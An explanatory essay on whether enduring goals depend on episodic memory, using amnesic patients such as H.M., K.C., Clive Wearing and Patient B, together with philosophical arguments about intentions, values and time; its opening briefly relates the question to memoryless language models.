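# Whether enduring goals need episodic memory: the evidence from human amnesia

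## Kinds of memory and the patients who lost one of them

Some people survive brain damage that takes away their memory for events. They may speak fluently, reason well and recognise their families, yet be unable to recall anything that happened to them last week or, in a few cases, anything that ever happened to them. On one view, such people cannot have lasting goals, because someone who cannot remember wanting a thing yesterday, or picture having it tomorrow, should have only the wants of the moment. The same question has recently come up about language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a model can run without keeping any memory from one session to the next. This lack of memory removes one reason to worry about a model's behaviour only if lasting goals depend on remembering events, since the model then cannot have any. Researchers have been studying the question directly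 in people with amnesia since the 1950s.

### Four kinds of memory

Episodic memory is memory of particular events in one's own life, recalled as things one lived through, such as eating breakfast this morning. Semantic memory is memory of facts and concepts without recall of learning them. Most people know that Paris is the capital of France but don't remember when they learned it. Davies and Clayton (2024), in *Is episodic-like memory like episodic memory?*, describe the difference as one between remembering and knowing. Procedural memory covers skills (such as riding a bicycle), habits and conditioned responses, which show in behaviour and need no conscious recall. Working memory holds a small amount of information for immediate use, such as a phone number one is about to dial.

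Semantic memory includes facts about oneself. A woman can know that she grew up on a farm, dislikes flying and wants her daughter to finish school without remembering any scene from the farm, the airport or the school. Semantic and episodic memory are usually mixed in a healthy person, and it takes an injury to separate them. As Davies and Clayton point out, the memory of a particular trip to the shops relies on general knowledge of what happens in shops, and the brain rebuilds the event from fragments instead of replaying a recording.

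Anterograde amnesia is the inability to form lasting new memories after the onset of brain damage; retrograde amnesia is the loss of memories formed before it. According to *Classic and recent advances in understanding amnesia* (Allen, 2018), most patients have some of each, and the retrograde loss tends to be worst for the period just before the damage. The causes include head injury, lack of oxygen, surgery, viral infection and long-term alcoholism. The damage most often lies in the hippocampus, a curved structure deep in the temporal lobe on each side of the brain, or in the surrounding tissue of the medial temporal lobe. Such damage generally leaves procedural memory intact and spares much of the patient's earlier knowledge. Patients can usually hold a string of digits in mind as well as anyone, provided nobody distracts them. Researchers disagree about how many new facts patients can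 learn.

Developmental amnesia is severe episodic memory loss caused by hippocampal damage at birth or in childhood. People with this condition learn facts as they grow up, though Allen notes that laboratory studies suggest they learn them more slowly than others do. Their cases are valuable for studying goals because someone whose hippocampus was damaged in infancy had little chance to form goals with the help of episodic memory, whereas an adult who becomes amnesic at 30 may still be pursuing goals he formed before losing it.

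### Henry Molaison (H.M.)

Scientists knew Henry Molaison, from Connecticut, as H.M. until his death in 2008. He had minor epileptic seizures from the age of ten and major ones from his mid-teens, and by 27 he was too ill to work. His surgeon, William Scoville, had until then been removing medial temporal tissue in patients with psychosis. As *From Phineas Gage and Monsieur Leborgne to H.M.* recounts, Scoville noticed that the operation also reduced seizures in two women with epilepsy. Recordings of Molaison's brain activity showed no single source for his seizures, so in 1953 Scoville operated on both sides, removing much of the hippocampus and the cortex next to it. He also removed the amygdala, a structure just in front of the hippocampus that has a large part in emotion, as Scoville and Milner (1957) made clear in the first full report.

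The operation reduced Molaison's seizures, as Scoville had intended, from more than 50 major convulsions a year to one every two or three years. But he stopped forming lasting memories of what happened to him. *Further analysis of the hippocampal amnesic syndrome* (Milner, Corkin and Teuber, 1968) described his life 14 years after the operation. He did not recognise neighbours who had got to know him since then. He gave his date of birth correctly but always underestimated his age. In 1966 his father took him to see his mother in hospital three times within a week, the last time on the morning he left for tests in Boston. He seemed to remember none of the visits. On the journey he felt uneasy and wondered whether something was wrong with one of his parents, but could not say which. By the next day the unease had gone. It had lasted about as long as the knowledge behind it, roughly as one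 would expect if caring about something depends on remembering why.

Many of his other abilities survived. Milner and colleagues put his IQ at 104 shortly before the operation and 118 nine years after it, a rise they thought might reflect the drop in seizures, but he scored 64 on a memory scale whose average is about 100. He could also learn skills. Brenda Milner had him trace the outline of a star while he watched his hand in a mirror, which most people find difficult at first. His errors fell from about 30 on the first attempt to five or six on the tenth, and by the third day he made almost none, though he had no memory of having done the task before. He also learned a few new facts. He could draw an accurate floor plan of the bungalow his family had moved to five years after the surgery, and he knew that President Kennedy had been assassinated.

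How much of his earlier life he remembered is less certain. In 1968 the researchers believed that he could recall incidents from school, a high-school attachment and his early jobs, though he was somewhat vague about the two years before the operation. Later interviews suggested that his old memories were less detailed than this. When an interviewer pressed him for a favourite memory of his mother, he offered facts about his parents but could not describe a single event from a particular time.

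H.M. was for decades the textbook case of a man without a hippocampus, but when Annese, Schenker-Ahmed and colleagues (2014) sliced and reconstructed his brain for *Postmortem Examination*, they found a significant amount of hippocampal tissue still in place. Augustinack and colleagues (2014), in *H.M.'s contributions to neuroscience*, put the surviving tail of the hippocampus at about two centimetres. Nobody established whether this tissue functioned while he was alive. Annese and colleagues also found widespread damage in the deep white matter, some of which may have come with age, since he died at 82. He also had a small lesion in the left orbitofrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobe above the eye, which helps people weigh rewards and behave acceptably around others.

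### Kent Cochrane (K.C.)

K.C. was Kent Cochrane, a Canadian who worked in quality control and deliveries at an engineering plant. In October 1981, aged 30, he had a motorcycle accident. Surgeons removed a blood clot pressing on the left side of his brain, and the pressure inside his skull apparently cut off the blood supply to part of the back of the left hemisphere. He regained consciousness after three days and appeared to recognise his mother after about a week. The extent of his memory loss became clear only when he went home six months later, according to the review of his history in *Neuropathology of a remarkable case of memory impairment informs human memory* (Gao, Keith and colleagues, 2020).

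Like H.M., he could no longer remember new events. He had also lost his memory of every event in his life before the injury, which H.M. had not, at least on the early account of H.M.'s memory. Researchers took him back to houses where he had lived and schools he had attended, and showed him family photographs. He could name the people he had known before 1981 but could not recollect any of the occasions in the pictures. He also could not imagine events in his own future. This makes him a harder test than H.M. for any claim that goals depend on episodic memory, because his goals could not have depended on memories of his youth.

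His general knowledge was much better preserved. His IQ was average, and he could read, reason, play chess and the piano, and explain how to change a tyre. With repeated exposure he relearned the names of co-workers and the technical terms of his old job, but he could say nothing about his own dealings with those people, even when he looked at photographs of himself beside them. He also learned some computing after the accident through vanishing cues, a method that gives the learner fewer letters of the answer each round until he can produce it alone. What he learned this way tended to be inflexible and hard to apply in new situations.

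K.C. died in 2014, and his family gave his brain to research. Gao and colleagues scanned it, corrected for the shrinkage that preservation causes, and compared it with scans of 22 healthy people of about the same age. His right hippocampus was 91 per cent smaller than their average, and his left was 83 per cent smaller. The entorhinal cortex, the main gateway into the hippocampus, was at least 70 per cent smaller on both sides. His amygdalas were a little over half the average volume, but that difference was not statistically significant. Under the microscope, the amygdala tissue looked mostly preserved, in sharp contrast to H.M.'s.

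The injury also extended well beyond the temporal lobes. It damaged an area about five centimetres long in the left frontal lobe, another of about three centimetres in the visual cortex, and the left thalamus, a relay station in the middle of the brain. Bruising also scarred the orbitofrontal cortex. Before the accident, K.C. had been a boisterous man who stayed out late in bars, went to Mardi Gras with his fraternity brothers and took risks that probably contributed to several mishaps. The crash had a lasting effect on his personality as well as his memory. Because his frontal lobe was damaged too, it would be rash to attribute the personality change to the damage in his hippocampus.

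### Clive Wearing

Clive Wearing was a British musician and a pioneer in the revival of Renaissance music. In 1985 he developed herpes encephalitis, a brain infection caused by the virus that causes cold sores. Davies and Clayton write that the infection effectively destroyed his hippocampus. He forgets faster than almost any other patient on record. The neurologist Oliver Sacks, who met him, recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Wearing could still conduct a symphony, but within five seconds of finishing it had no memory of having done so.

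Davies and Clayton describe Wearing's semantic memory as largely unaffected, but the psychologists who tested him over the first decade of his illness found deficits in both semantic and episodic memory. Their evidence is better because they examined him. The semantic deficits also suggest that the virus damaged more than the medial temporal lobe, since amnesic patients who have lost general knowledge typically have damage on the outer side of the lobe as well. Wearing is therefore a better example of severe amnesia than of the loss of episodic memory alone.

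He was also convinced, for more than nine years, that he had only just woken up, and he filled his diary with this belief. The psychologists who reported it judged it to be a delusion and not a consequence of the amnesia, which would mean that it doesn't show what life without episodic memory is like. Wilson, Kopelman and Kapur (2008), in *Prominent and persistent loss of self-awareness in amnesia*, were still weighing three explanations: delusion, impaired consciousness and a way of coping. H.M. may have had a similar experience, since he often said that his state was "like waking from a dream", but he meant this as a figure of speech and it did not take over his days.

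### Hunger, pain and the missing amygdala

Milner and colleagues reported in 1968 that H.M. seldom mentioned being hungry, even when a meal was late, though he ate normally once somebody put food in front of him. They also reported that he did not complain of headaches or stomach-aches, and that Scoville had remarked on his apparent lack of sexual interest. Someone who thinks that motivation depends on memory could take H.M. as proof, because he forgot his past and seemed to stop wanting things.

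Hebben, Corkin and colleagues (1985) tested that reading in *Diminished ability to interpret and report internal states*. They measured how well H.M., then 54, perceived painful heat and compared this with his other bodily senses. They also had him rate his hunger and thirst before and after meals. He was poor at identifying painful stimuli, and his hunger and thirst ratings did not change after meals. To test whether his memory loss was the cause, they compared him with five other people who had global amnesia. They concluded that it did not explain these deficits and attributed them to the removal of his amygdala.

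That conclusion is better supported in ruling out amnesia than in implicating the amygdala. If other people with amnesia can tell that they are hungry, amnesia alone does not abolish hunger. The evidence for the amygdala is more indirect, because comparing H.M. with other amnesic patients cannot by itself separate the effect of losing the amygdala from the effects of losing the other tissue Scoville removed, and a group of five is small. *Remembering Henry Molaison* (Brain Blogger, 2014), reporting on the post-mortem work, extended the same explanation to his muted emotions, poor motivation and lack of initiative, but said only that the loss of the amygdala "may" explain them. Other possible causes include the orbitofrontal lesion, decades of anticonvulsant drugs, and a life in which other people decided nearly everything for him.

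H.M.'s flatness and Wearing's agitation are therefore poor evidence about how memory loss affects motivation. K.C.'s case is hard to interpret because his brain damage was so widespread that, according to Gao and colleagues, matching a particular deficit to a particular site is difficult, perhaps impossible.

Injuries that span several brain regions can still support some inferences. If a patient keeps an ability, the tissue he lost was probably not essential to it, and the more he lost, the more the finding shows. A lost ability is harder to interpret because any of the damaged regions might be responsible. Gao and colleagues reason this way about K.C. and chess, and the same reasoning applies to goals. A lasting preference in a man with his injuries is therefore stronger evidence than a missing one. K.C. still had some hippocampal tissue, including a fairly well-preserved part at the back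 on the right. This would matter if the dispute were about the hippocampus, but it is about remembering events, and K.C. did no better than chance when researchers asked him merely to recognise events from his own life.

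## What an enduring goal is, and the argument that it needs episodic memory

People use the phrase "long-term goal" for at least three different things. A woman may care about her health, decide on Tuesday to see a doctor on Friday, and then spend a year completing the treatment the doctor prescribes. Her concern for her health is a standing value, a lasting preference, attachment or principle that guides choice whenever it becomes relevant. Her decision about Friday is an intention, made at a particular time to do a particular thing later. The year of treatment is a project, a goal she pursues through many steps, for which she needs to know what she has done so far.

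Suppose she now loses the ability to remember events. Her concern for her health might not change. She can still refuse a cigarette, because the offer itself prompts the decision and she doesn't need to recall any earlier refusal. She is much more likely to miss the appointment. She has to remember it for three days, possibly without any reminder, and it has to come to mind on Friday, not Saturday. Psychologists call this ability prospective memory. Following the treatment is harder still, because the information she needs keeps changing. To take the right dose today, she must know whether she has already taken it. If she can't remember breakfast, she may take it twice, however much she cares about her health.

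### Intentions as commitments

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave the most influential account of what an intention adds to a wish. His *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987) treats intentions as parts of larger plans that people use to organise their activities over time and with one another. A man who intends to go to the library this afternoon has settled the question of whether to go. He normally stops debating it and keeps the intention until the afternoon, unless he learns something new or comes to want something else. Bratman wrote that such an intention "resists reconsideration: it has a characteristic stability or inertia" (quoted in Makowski, 2016, *Intention inertia and the plasticity of planning*).

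Bratman thought that people need this stability because deliberation takes time and they have little to spare. Once a woman has settled on Friday, she can arrange a lift and tell her employer, and other people can rely on her. Someone who forgets each decision loses these benefits, and may make the same sensible decision repeatedly without ever reaching the next step.

Bratman's theory is mainly about when people should reconsider a decision. Makowski points out that Bratman deliberately set aside intentions that people abandon without reconsidering them. Makowski is interested in people whose surroundings keep upsetting their plans, but forgetting can also end an intention without the person changing her mind. The value behind the intention may remain, so the woman may want to set off at once if a nurse rings on Friday morning.

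Projects have the structure Bratman found in plans, which contain smaller plans in a certain order and are usually incomplete. In Makowski's example, a traveller planning a trip to Japan must check her schedule before buying tickets but can choose a hotel later. This works only if she can later find out which steps she has already done.

### Two arguments for necessity

One argument that lasting goals need episodic memory runs through imagination:

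1. To have a lasting goal, a person must value an outcome that lies in the future.
2. To value a future outcome, she must imagine it as an experience of her own.
3. To imagine a future experience of her own, she needs episodic memory.
4. Therefore, a person without episodic memory cannot have a lasting goal.

The argument is valid, so anyone who rejects its conclusion must reject a premise. K.C. could not imagine events in his own future, which fits the premise that such imagining needs episodic memory. The premise that valuing requires imagining looks doubtful even without experiments, because people write wills and worry about what will happen to their children after they die, though they don't expect to experience those outcomes. A defender could limit the premise to outcomes the person will live to see, but would then have to explain why a parent must picture herself in her own old age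 to care about it, when she can care about her daughter's old age without picturing herself there.

The opening premise also fits some goals better than others. Intentions and projects aim at something later, but a man who values honesty may refuse to lie without aiming at any future outcome.

A separate argument runs through storage:

1. A goal lasts only if the person retains it from one time to another.
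2. To retain a goal, she must remember adopting it.
3. Remembering adopting a goal is episodic memory.
4. Therefore, a person without episodic memory cannot have a lasting goal.

This argument confuses retaining a goal with remembering where it came from. Few people can recall the day they began to love a sister or to hate cruelty, and often there was no such day. An intention does begin at a particular time, but it too can outlast the memory of its beginning. The woman needs to retain only that she is seeing the doctor on Friday, and she could read this in a diary without recalling Tuesday.

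Hoerl (1999), in *Memory, Amnesia, and the Past*, retells how an amnesic patient, N.A., did something close to this. During a routine examination, N.A. repeatedly tried to recall a question he had wanted to ask. Finally he searched his pockets and found a note that read "Ask Dr. Squire if my memory is getting better". He still knew that he wanted to ask something, but he needed the note to know what it was.

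A weaker version of the storage argument is harder to dismiss. Every lasting goal needs some lasting trace, in the brain or outside it. Values formed before an injury already have one, but a decision made afterwards has to leave a new one. People with anterograde amnesia have trouble learning new facts as well as remembering new events, so they may lose most new intentions even though intentions don't, in principle, depend on episodic memory.

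### Whether a goal must belong to a life story

Bratman's later work suggests a reply to someone who accepts all this but still feels that a goal is not fully a person's own if she has forgotten its origin. As Millgram (2013) explains it in *Segmented Agency*, a policy is an open-ended plan to act in a certain way whenever a certain kind of case comes up. To value something, on this account, is to want it and to have a policy of treating that want as a good reason when deciding what to do. The policy has to meet several further conditions, but the ones Millgram lists don't include remembering having adopted it.

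Millgram connects this with an old question about personal identity. John Locke held that someone remains the same person over time because they keep memories from their earlier life. Recent followers of Locke also count other mental states, including intentions. Bratman gives policies a central place because they last for years and govern which desires a person acts on. On this view, a woman's values help make her the same person over time, and can still do so after she loses her memories.

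The philosopher Galen Strawson went further in his 2004 essay "Against Narrativity". He denied both that everyone experiences life as a story and that a good life has to be lived as one. Strawson reported that he has little sense that the self he is now was there in the distant past or will be there in the distant future. He thought the past could still shape such a person, much as years of practice shape a musician's playing even if the musician recalls none of them. Strawson called people like himself "Episodic", but he did not mean that they lack episodic memory. He could remember his past but didn't identify with the person in it. His example counts against the idea that values need a life story, but it cannot show that values survive amnesia.

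### How a single patient can refute a claim of necessity

In 2012 the philosopher Carl Craver gave the name "episodic necessity hypothesis" to the idea that distinctively human capacities depend on episodic memory. It could apply to the capacity for lasting goals. Craver tests the hypothesis with much the same reasoning that Gao and colleagues applied to K.C.'s chess. One patient who has the capacity but no episodic memory shows that episodic memory is not necessary for it, while a patient who lacks both proves little. For this to work, researchers have to show that the patient really has no episodic memory, and that he has the capacity itself and not just the words that go with it.

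If K.C. went on loving his family after his accident, episodic memory is not necessary for having an attachment, but it might still be necessary for acquiring one. Developmental amnesia is the better test of whether it is necessary for acquiring one.

Episodic memory might also be helpful for enduring goals without being necessary. If amnesic patients in a group study do worse on average than healthy people, episodic memory may well help with the task. But if some severely amnesic patients in the group do as well as the healthy people, it is not necessary for the task.

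### Hoerl on the past and the future

Hoerl argues that nobody can grasp what past and future are without memories of particular events, and that this holds throughout life, not only while a child is learning the words. This claim would give the imagination argument a deeper foundation. If he is right, a person with no such memories cannot aim at anything in the future, because she has no concept of the future.

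The argument relies on a distinction that the philosopher J. E. McTaggart drew between two ways of ordering events. The B-series orders them as earlier or later, and this order never changes. The first moon landing, for example, will always be later than the Second World War. The A-series sorts events into past, present and future, and an event's place in it changes as time passes. Someone could know the date of every event in history and still not know what time it is now. Hoerl borrows an example from John Perry, in which a professor arrives on time for a meeting at noon. To explain why he gets up when he does, we need his belief that it is noon now as well as his belief that the meeting starts at noon.

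H.M. seems to have understood the A-series. During a two-week stay at a research centre, he rang for the night nurse on three nights and asked, with many apologies, where he was and how he had got there. He understood that things had happened to him that he could no longer remember, so he had some idea of the past. Hoerl considers two possible sources for this idea: the facts H.M. still knew, and the events from before his operation that he could still recall.

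Hoerl rejects the facts, arguing that the past can affect people without making them think about it. He cites an experiment in which the psychologist Édouard Claparède hid a pin between his fingers and pricked the hand of a woman with Korsakoff syndrome, a memory disorder most often caused by heavy drinking. A few minutes later she had forgotten the prick, but she pulled her hand back when he reached for it again. When he asked why, she said that people sometimes have pins hidden in their hands. She spoke in the present tense and never recognised the idea as a memory. Hoerl concludes that H.M.'s grasp of the past came from the events he could still remember.

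The pin is weaker evidence than it looks. It shows that one kind of trace produces no thought about the past, but the woman may still have had the concept of the past and failed to apply it to the pin. Many facts are also explicitly about the past, such as the fact that one grew up on a farm. Hoerl could reply that a person must understand the past tense before such a fact means anything to her, but he would then need a separate reason to think that only episodic memory can supply that understanding. McCormack replied to him the same year in *Temporal Concepts and Episodic Memory* (1999), questioning whether it was plausible to describe severely amnesic patients as having no concept of the past.

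K.C. could not recall a single event from his life. In an interview printed in *Individuals with episodic amnesia are not stuck in time* (Craver, Kwan and colleagues, 2014), he defined the future as "events that haven't happened yet" and the past as events that had already happened. He said that nobody can change the past, and that a murderer cannot later undo the murder, but he thought people could change the future "by doing different things". When asked why a future event will not always be in the future, he replied that time moves on.

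He could also put events from his own life in order. Craver and colleagues gave him 15 personal events from 1960 to 1981 to place on a timeline, and he put ten in the right sequence. Of the five he misplaced, four were events he did not know about, including three accidents in which he had lost consciousness. But he placed events closer together and nearer to the present than they were, perhaps because he thought he was about ten years younger than he was.

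K.C. might have learned to talk about time without appreciating what it means, much as people blind from birth can use visual metaphors. Craver and colleagues raised this worry and had him fill in a questionnaire on attitudes to time. His score for living for present pleasure was in the lowest one per cent, and his score for fatalism was only slightly higher. He scored highest on feeling positive about his past and on orientation towards the future. His choices between sooner and later rewards, which resembled those of healthy people, are better evidence that the future mattered to him, because the questionnaire still relied on what he said.

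K.C.'s answers about regret were less complete. He could explain the word and suggested that someone might regret losing a large sum of money, but he could not think of anything that he, his mother or Richard Nixon might regret. Hoerl argued in 2017 that this points to a gap in K.C.'s understanding of time, and that he may not have appreciated that something else could have happened at the moment of his accident. That is possible, but K.C.'s frontal lobe damage, or the calm and contentment he showed by then, could also explain his answers. He may also have found it hard to imagine the alternatives in enough detail to regret anything. And he said that people can change the future by acting differently, which suggests he understood that events can turn out in more than one way.

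K.C.'s answers therefore count strongly against Hoerl's claim that grasping time requires episodic memories throughout life, but they don't show that a child could learn what the past is without episodic memories. Some evidence on that comes from three young people with developmental amnesia whom Faraneh Vargha-Khadem and colleagues described in 1997. All three had normal language, attended mainstream schools, and could answer questions in the past tense.

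### Patient B and the two-second memory

On 31 May 1926 Franz Breundl, a 24-year-old skilled worker at a German iron foundry, breathed carbon monoxide at work and lost consciousness. Gustav Störring and Ernst Grünthal, who studied him over the following years, called him B. *Remembering Mr B* (Craver, Graham and Rosenbaum, 2014) reports Störring's conclusion that B. could not retain anything in consciousness for longer than two seconds. Yet B. fled from a hospital, which takes much longer than two seconds.

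If B. had needed to store an intention to escape, he should have lost it before he reached the door. A standing value, such as a dislike of hospitals or a wish to be at home, could explain his flight instead. Every glance at a ward or a corridor would have revived the wish to leave, and he would have kept walking without remembering that he had decided to. To an onlooker, he would have seemed to be carrying out a plan. The difference would show once he could no longer see anything that looked like a hospital, because a wish that depended on his surroundings should then fade, while a stored intention would keep him going.

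His life at home was similar. Staniloiu and Markowitsch (2012), in *The Remains of the Day in Dissociative Amnesia*, report that he married his fiancée in 1933 but kept introducing her as his fiancée. He was always as happy to see her as if he had just fallen in love. When they climbed a mountain he helped her, because he knew from before the accident that she found climbing difficult. He relied on clues for what he could not remember, and once worked out that it was Sunday because he was wearing a suit. His attachment had lasted, and he could act on it using knowledge from before the accident.

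Doctors disputed B.'s diagnosis from early on. Some German psychologists suspected him of malingering, while others thought his symptoms were a psychiatric reaction to the original poisoning (Washington University in St. Louis, *Man with two-second memory subject of scholarly debate*, 2010). The argument over whether the case was authentic lasted nearly three decades (Graham, *Remembering Mr. B*, 2011). Zangwill (*The Grünthal-Störring Case of Amnesic Syndrome*, 1967) reviewed the case and suggested that B. may have begun to exaggerate his memory loss hysterically during an early period of confusion that had a physical cause. Tyndel, in a letter also titled *The Grunthal-Storring Case of Amnesic Syndrome* (1967), compared B. with patients claiming disability pensions and speculated that he had been under enough strain before the accident to need an escape.

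Modern opinions about B.'s diagnosis differ. Graham tentatively diagnosed damage to the part of working memory that controls attention. Staniloiu and Markowitsch think doctors today would probably classify the case as functional amnesia, meaning memory loss that brain damage doesn't explain. If B.'s memory lasted longer than two seconds, he may have left the hospital acting on an ordinary intention. He also remembered his youth well, so even on Störring's diagnosis he had not lost all his episodic memories. His case illustrates well how a value can be mistaken for an intention, but K.C. is a much safer counterexample to the claim that enduring goals need episodic memory.

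## Whether people with amnesia can imagine their future

In 1985 the psychologist Endel Tulving, who developed the theory of episodic memory, published an interview in which he asked K.C. what he would be doing the next day. K.C. said nothing for 15 seconds and then replied that he didn't know. He could repeat the question when Tulving checked, so he had not lost track of it. When Tulving asked him to describe his state of mind as he tried to think about tomorrow, he answered, "Blank, I guess". *Individuals with amnesia are not stuck in time* (Kwan, 2015) also quotes K.C. comparing it to being in an empty room and having somebody tell him to go and find a chair.

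Episodic future thinking is the ability to imagine a specific event in one's own future in experiential detail. K.C. had lost it along with his memories, as one would expect if imagining a future experience requires episodic memory. But Tulving's question required K.C. both to remember his plans and to imagine the future. Someone who has forgotten his plans cannot report them, though he might still be able to picture a plausible day if he were free to make it up. Reports about H.M. are ambiguous in the same way. In 1992 he said that tomorrow he would do "whatever is beneficial". At other times, according to researchers who had worked with him, he answered questions about his future with something from the distant past or did not answer at all (Mullally and Maguire, 2014, *Memory, Imagination, and Predicting the Future*).

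Another patient, D.B., seemed to have trouble thinking about the future only when it involved his own life. He had brain damage from lack of oxygen, and his episodic memory was as poor as K.C.'s. Klein, Loftus and Kihlstrom reported in 2002 that he could not imagine events in his own future, such as his next birthday, but could discuss what might happen in the world at large, such as medical breakthroughs. His memory of the past showed the same split between his own life and public events.

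K.C. and D.B. both had widespread brain damage, however, and Mullally and Maguire note that patients with damage to the frontal or parietal lobes can also have trouble imagining events. The two men might therefore have lost memory and imagination through damage to different brain areas. To test whether the same damage impairs both abilities, researchers needed patients with smaller injuries and a task that did not require them to know their own plans.

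### Imagining a beach

Hassabis, Kumaran and colleagues (2007) ran the first systematic test of this kind in *Patients with hippocampal amnesia cannot imagine new experiences*. They tested five men with amnesia, aged 24 to 70, whose damage appeared on brain scans to involve only the hippocampus. All five had trouble forming new memories, and their loss of earlier personal memories went back at least ten years and, in the worst case, a whole lifetime. Their language and older general knowledge were normal. The researchers matched each patient with two healthy men of similar age, education and IQ.

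Each man heard ten prompts. Seven described ordinary settings, such as a pub, a museum or a white sandy beach in a tropical bay. The other three concerned things that might really happen to him: an event over the next weekend, an event at Christmas, and a meeting with a friend. The researchers told the men to invent something new rather than describe a memory, and to give as much detail as they could. A card summarising the prompt stayed on the table so that nobody would fail simply because he forgot the task.

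The main score ran from 0 to 60 and combined several measures of how rich the imagined experience was. The researchers counted the details in each description, and a scorer judged how clear a picture the description evoked. The men rated how vivid the scene was and how strongly they felt present in it. They also chose statements that fitted their experience, such as "it was a collection of separate images", and these choices were used to score spatial coherence.

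| Measure | Possible range | Patients' average | Healthy men's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall richness | 0 to 60 | 27.5 | 45.1 |
| Spatial details | 0 to 7 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
| People, animals and objects | 0 to 7 | 4.9 | 6.5 |
| Sensory details | 0 to 7 | 4.1 | 5.6 |
| Thoughts, emotions and actions | 0 to 7 | 2.8 | 5.5 |
| Spatial coherence | −6 to 6 | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Scorer's judgement of quality | 0 to 10 | 3.9 | 7.1 |

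The patients did worse on every one of these measures, although they found the task no harder than the healthy men did and rated their scenes as about equally vivid. They did not repeat themselves, so they probably were not forgetting what they had just said. They also did as badly on the invented settings, such as a tropical beach, as on their own futures. Because the invented settings were not tied to a particular time, this suggests that the patients' difficulty was not specifically with the future.

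One of the five, P01, performed normally. He had lost almost half the volume of each hippocampus and had virtually no reliable memories of events in his own life. Hassabis and colleagues suggested that his remaining hippocampal tissue might still have worked well enough to support imagination. They based this on a scan that showed activity in the tissue while he was learning facts, which does not establish what the tissue did when he imagined a scene.

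P01 may matter more to the argument about goals than the other four men together, since one clear exception would refute the premise that imagining a future experience requires episodic memory. Hassabis and colleagues cited him as evidence that people can imagine new experiences without an intact ability to retrieve old ones. A defender of the premise can reply that "virtually no" memories is still more than none, and that K.C., who had none, could not imagine his future. But P01 does rule out the idea that imagination declines in proportion to memory, because his memory was very poor and his imagination was as good as anyone's.

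### Why the studies disagree

Three years later, Squire, van der Horst and colleagues tested five patients with damage to both hippocampi and found that the patients imagined future events as well as healthy people did (*Role of the hippocampus in remembering the past and imagining the future*, 2010).

Differences in the extent of brain damage might explain the conflict. If people imagine the future mainly with areas outside the hippocampus, such as the medial frontal and lateral temporal cortex, only patients whose injuries reach those areas should have trouble doing so. Yet the men in the 2007 study had trouble even though their damage, too, seemed to stop at the hippocampus. Scans cannot settle the question because they measure how much tissue is left, not how well it works.

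The patients may also have differed in how much memory they had lost. Mullally and Maguire maintain that Squire's patients were not amnesic and had only mild memory problems, with performance that did not differ significantly from that of healthy people. Maguire was one of the researchers behind the 2007 study, so she is not a neutral judge, and other researchers describe Squire's patients as amnesic. If Mullally and Maguire are right, these patients cannot test the premise, because they still had episodic memory.

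A patient with severe anterograde amnesia may still remember his youth, and he could use those memories to imagine a future. *Amnesia and Future Thinking* (Cole, Morrison and colleagues, 2015) describes HCM, a man in his sixties who seems to have done this. He had suffered a brain haemorrhage and two head injuries and lived in a rehabilitation centre. He had few memories of his recent life and thought the year was a decade earlier than it was. He imagined fewer future events than three healthy people of similar age, and those he imagined were out of date. His brain damage was widespread and his working memory was poor, which might explain why he imagined fewer events but probably not why they were out of date. Old memories cannot explain every success, though, because P01 had lost his personal memories across four decades and had almost none to draw on.

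Differences in testing and scoring add to the uncertainty. When patients are free to choose what they imagine, they can rely on general knowledge of how such events usually go. A patient who knows that Christmas involves a tree, a large meal and visiting relatives can list many details without picturing any particular Christmas. He could then score well on a test that only counts details, even if he can't imagine a specific future event.

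In 2011, Race, Keane and Verfaellie tested whether patients might imagine events normally but be poor at telling stories about them. They asked patients with medial temporal damage to describe events from their recent and distant past and imagine events in their near and distant future. The patients gave unusually little detail in all four cases, and those with the worst memories also had the most trouble imagining the future. But they could tell detailed stories about drawings, so their narrative skills were not the main problem.

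Most of the evidence points to a real impairment. Cole and colleagues counted Squire's study as the exception among published work, and Maguire's group repeated the 2007 result in seven new patients. The size of the impairment depends partly on how much help patients get. Dede and colleagues found in 2016 that amnesic patients gave fuller accounts when the researchers prompted them extensively. A patient who stops after two sentences may therefore be able to say more with prompting.

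### Three explanations of the impairment

Daniel Schacter and Donna Rose Addis propose that people imagine the future by recombining details from events they remember, an idea they call the constructive episodic simulation hypothesis. A woman who imagines dinner with a friend next month might put the friend's face from one evening into a restaurant from another. If the hypothesis is correct, the premise is close to the truth, because a person who remembers no events has no details to recombine. The hypothesis would also predict HCM's outdated futures. However, patients with hippocampal damage often get lost, and Mullally and Maguire object that a failure to recombine remembered details does not explain why.

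Maguire and Demis Hassabis proposed instead that the hippocampus builds spatial scenes. Remembering a party, imagining a holiday and planning a route all involve placing things in a coherent space, so damage to a scene-building system would disrupt all three. This would explain why the patients in 2007 scored so low on spatial coherence and why they struggled to imagine made-up beaches as well as their own futures. One patient, trying to imagine a scene, complained, "There is no scene in front of me here." The proposal also fits the finding that such patients can vividly imagine a single object.

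Two other studies count against the scene account. In *Sparing of spatial mental imagery in patients with hippocampal lesions*, patients did as well as healthy people on four tasks that required spatial imagery, though they later had trouble remembering the materials. A 2022 study of people with temporal lobe epilepsy, *Compromised future thinking*, found that those with right-sided epilepsy imagined the future poorly but constructed scenes normally. Constructing a scene may therefore be only part of imagining the future.

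The remaining explanation is that patients lack details. Keven, Kurczek and colleagues (2018), in *Narrative construction is intact in episodic amnesia*, reasoned that patients might fail to imagine the future because they cannot think of details or cannot combine them into a whole. To separate these possibilities, they gave four amnesic patients a 24-page picture book about a boy and his dog who search for a runaway frog. They covered any print and asked each patient to tell the story as if to a child. The patients' stories contained as much relevant information as those of 11 healthy people and linked the events about equally well. Two patients left more events incomplete and mentioned the search less often than most healthy people did. The other two, who were very poor at imagining their own futures, matched the healthy group on every measure.

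Keven and colleagues concluded that the hippocampus helps people produce details but is not needed to bind them together. A 2007 study by Hassabis and colleagues seems to contradict this. They gave one patient photographs of relevant objects, along with sounds and smells, before asking him to imagine a scene, and he did no better than without them. The two findings may be compatible, because a picture book supplies finished scenes in order rather than loose objects. The reader does not have to construct a space and only has to explain how one scene leads to the next. The picture-book experiment shows that patients can follow and retell a connected series of events, but it does little to support or weaken the scene account.

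Kwan found stronger support for the view that sparse prompts make patients look more impaired than they are. Many studies give patients a single word, such as "coffee", and ask them to imagine a related future event. Kwan instead used specific prompts that were meaningful to each patient. People with mild to moderate amnesia then imagined their futures in appreciably more detail, and Kwan concluded that earlier research had probably overestimated their impairment. The improvement doesn't extend to the most severe cases, which matter most to a claim about people with no episodic memory.

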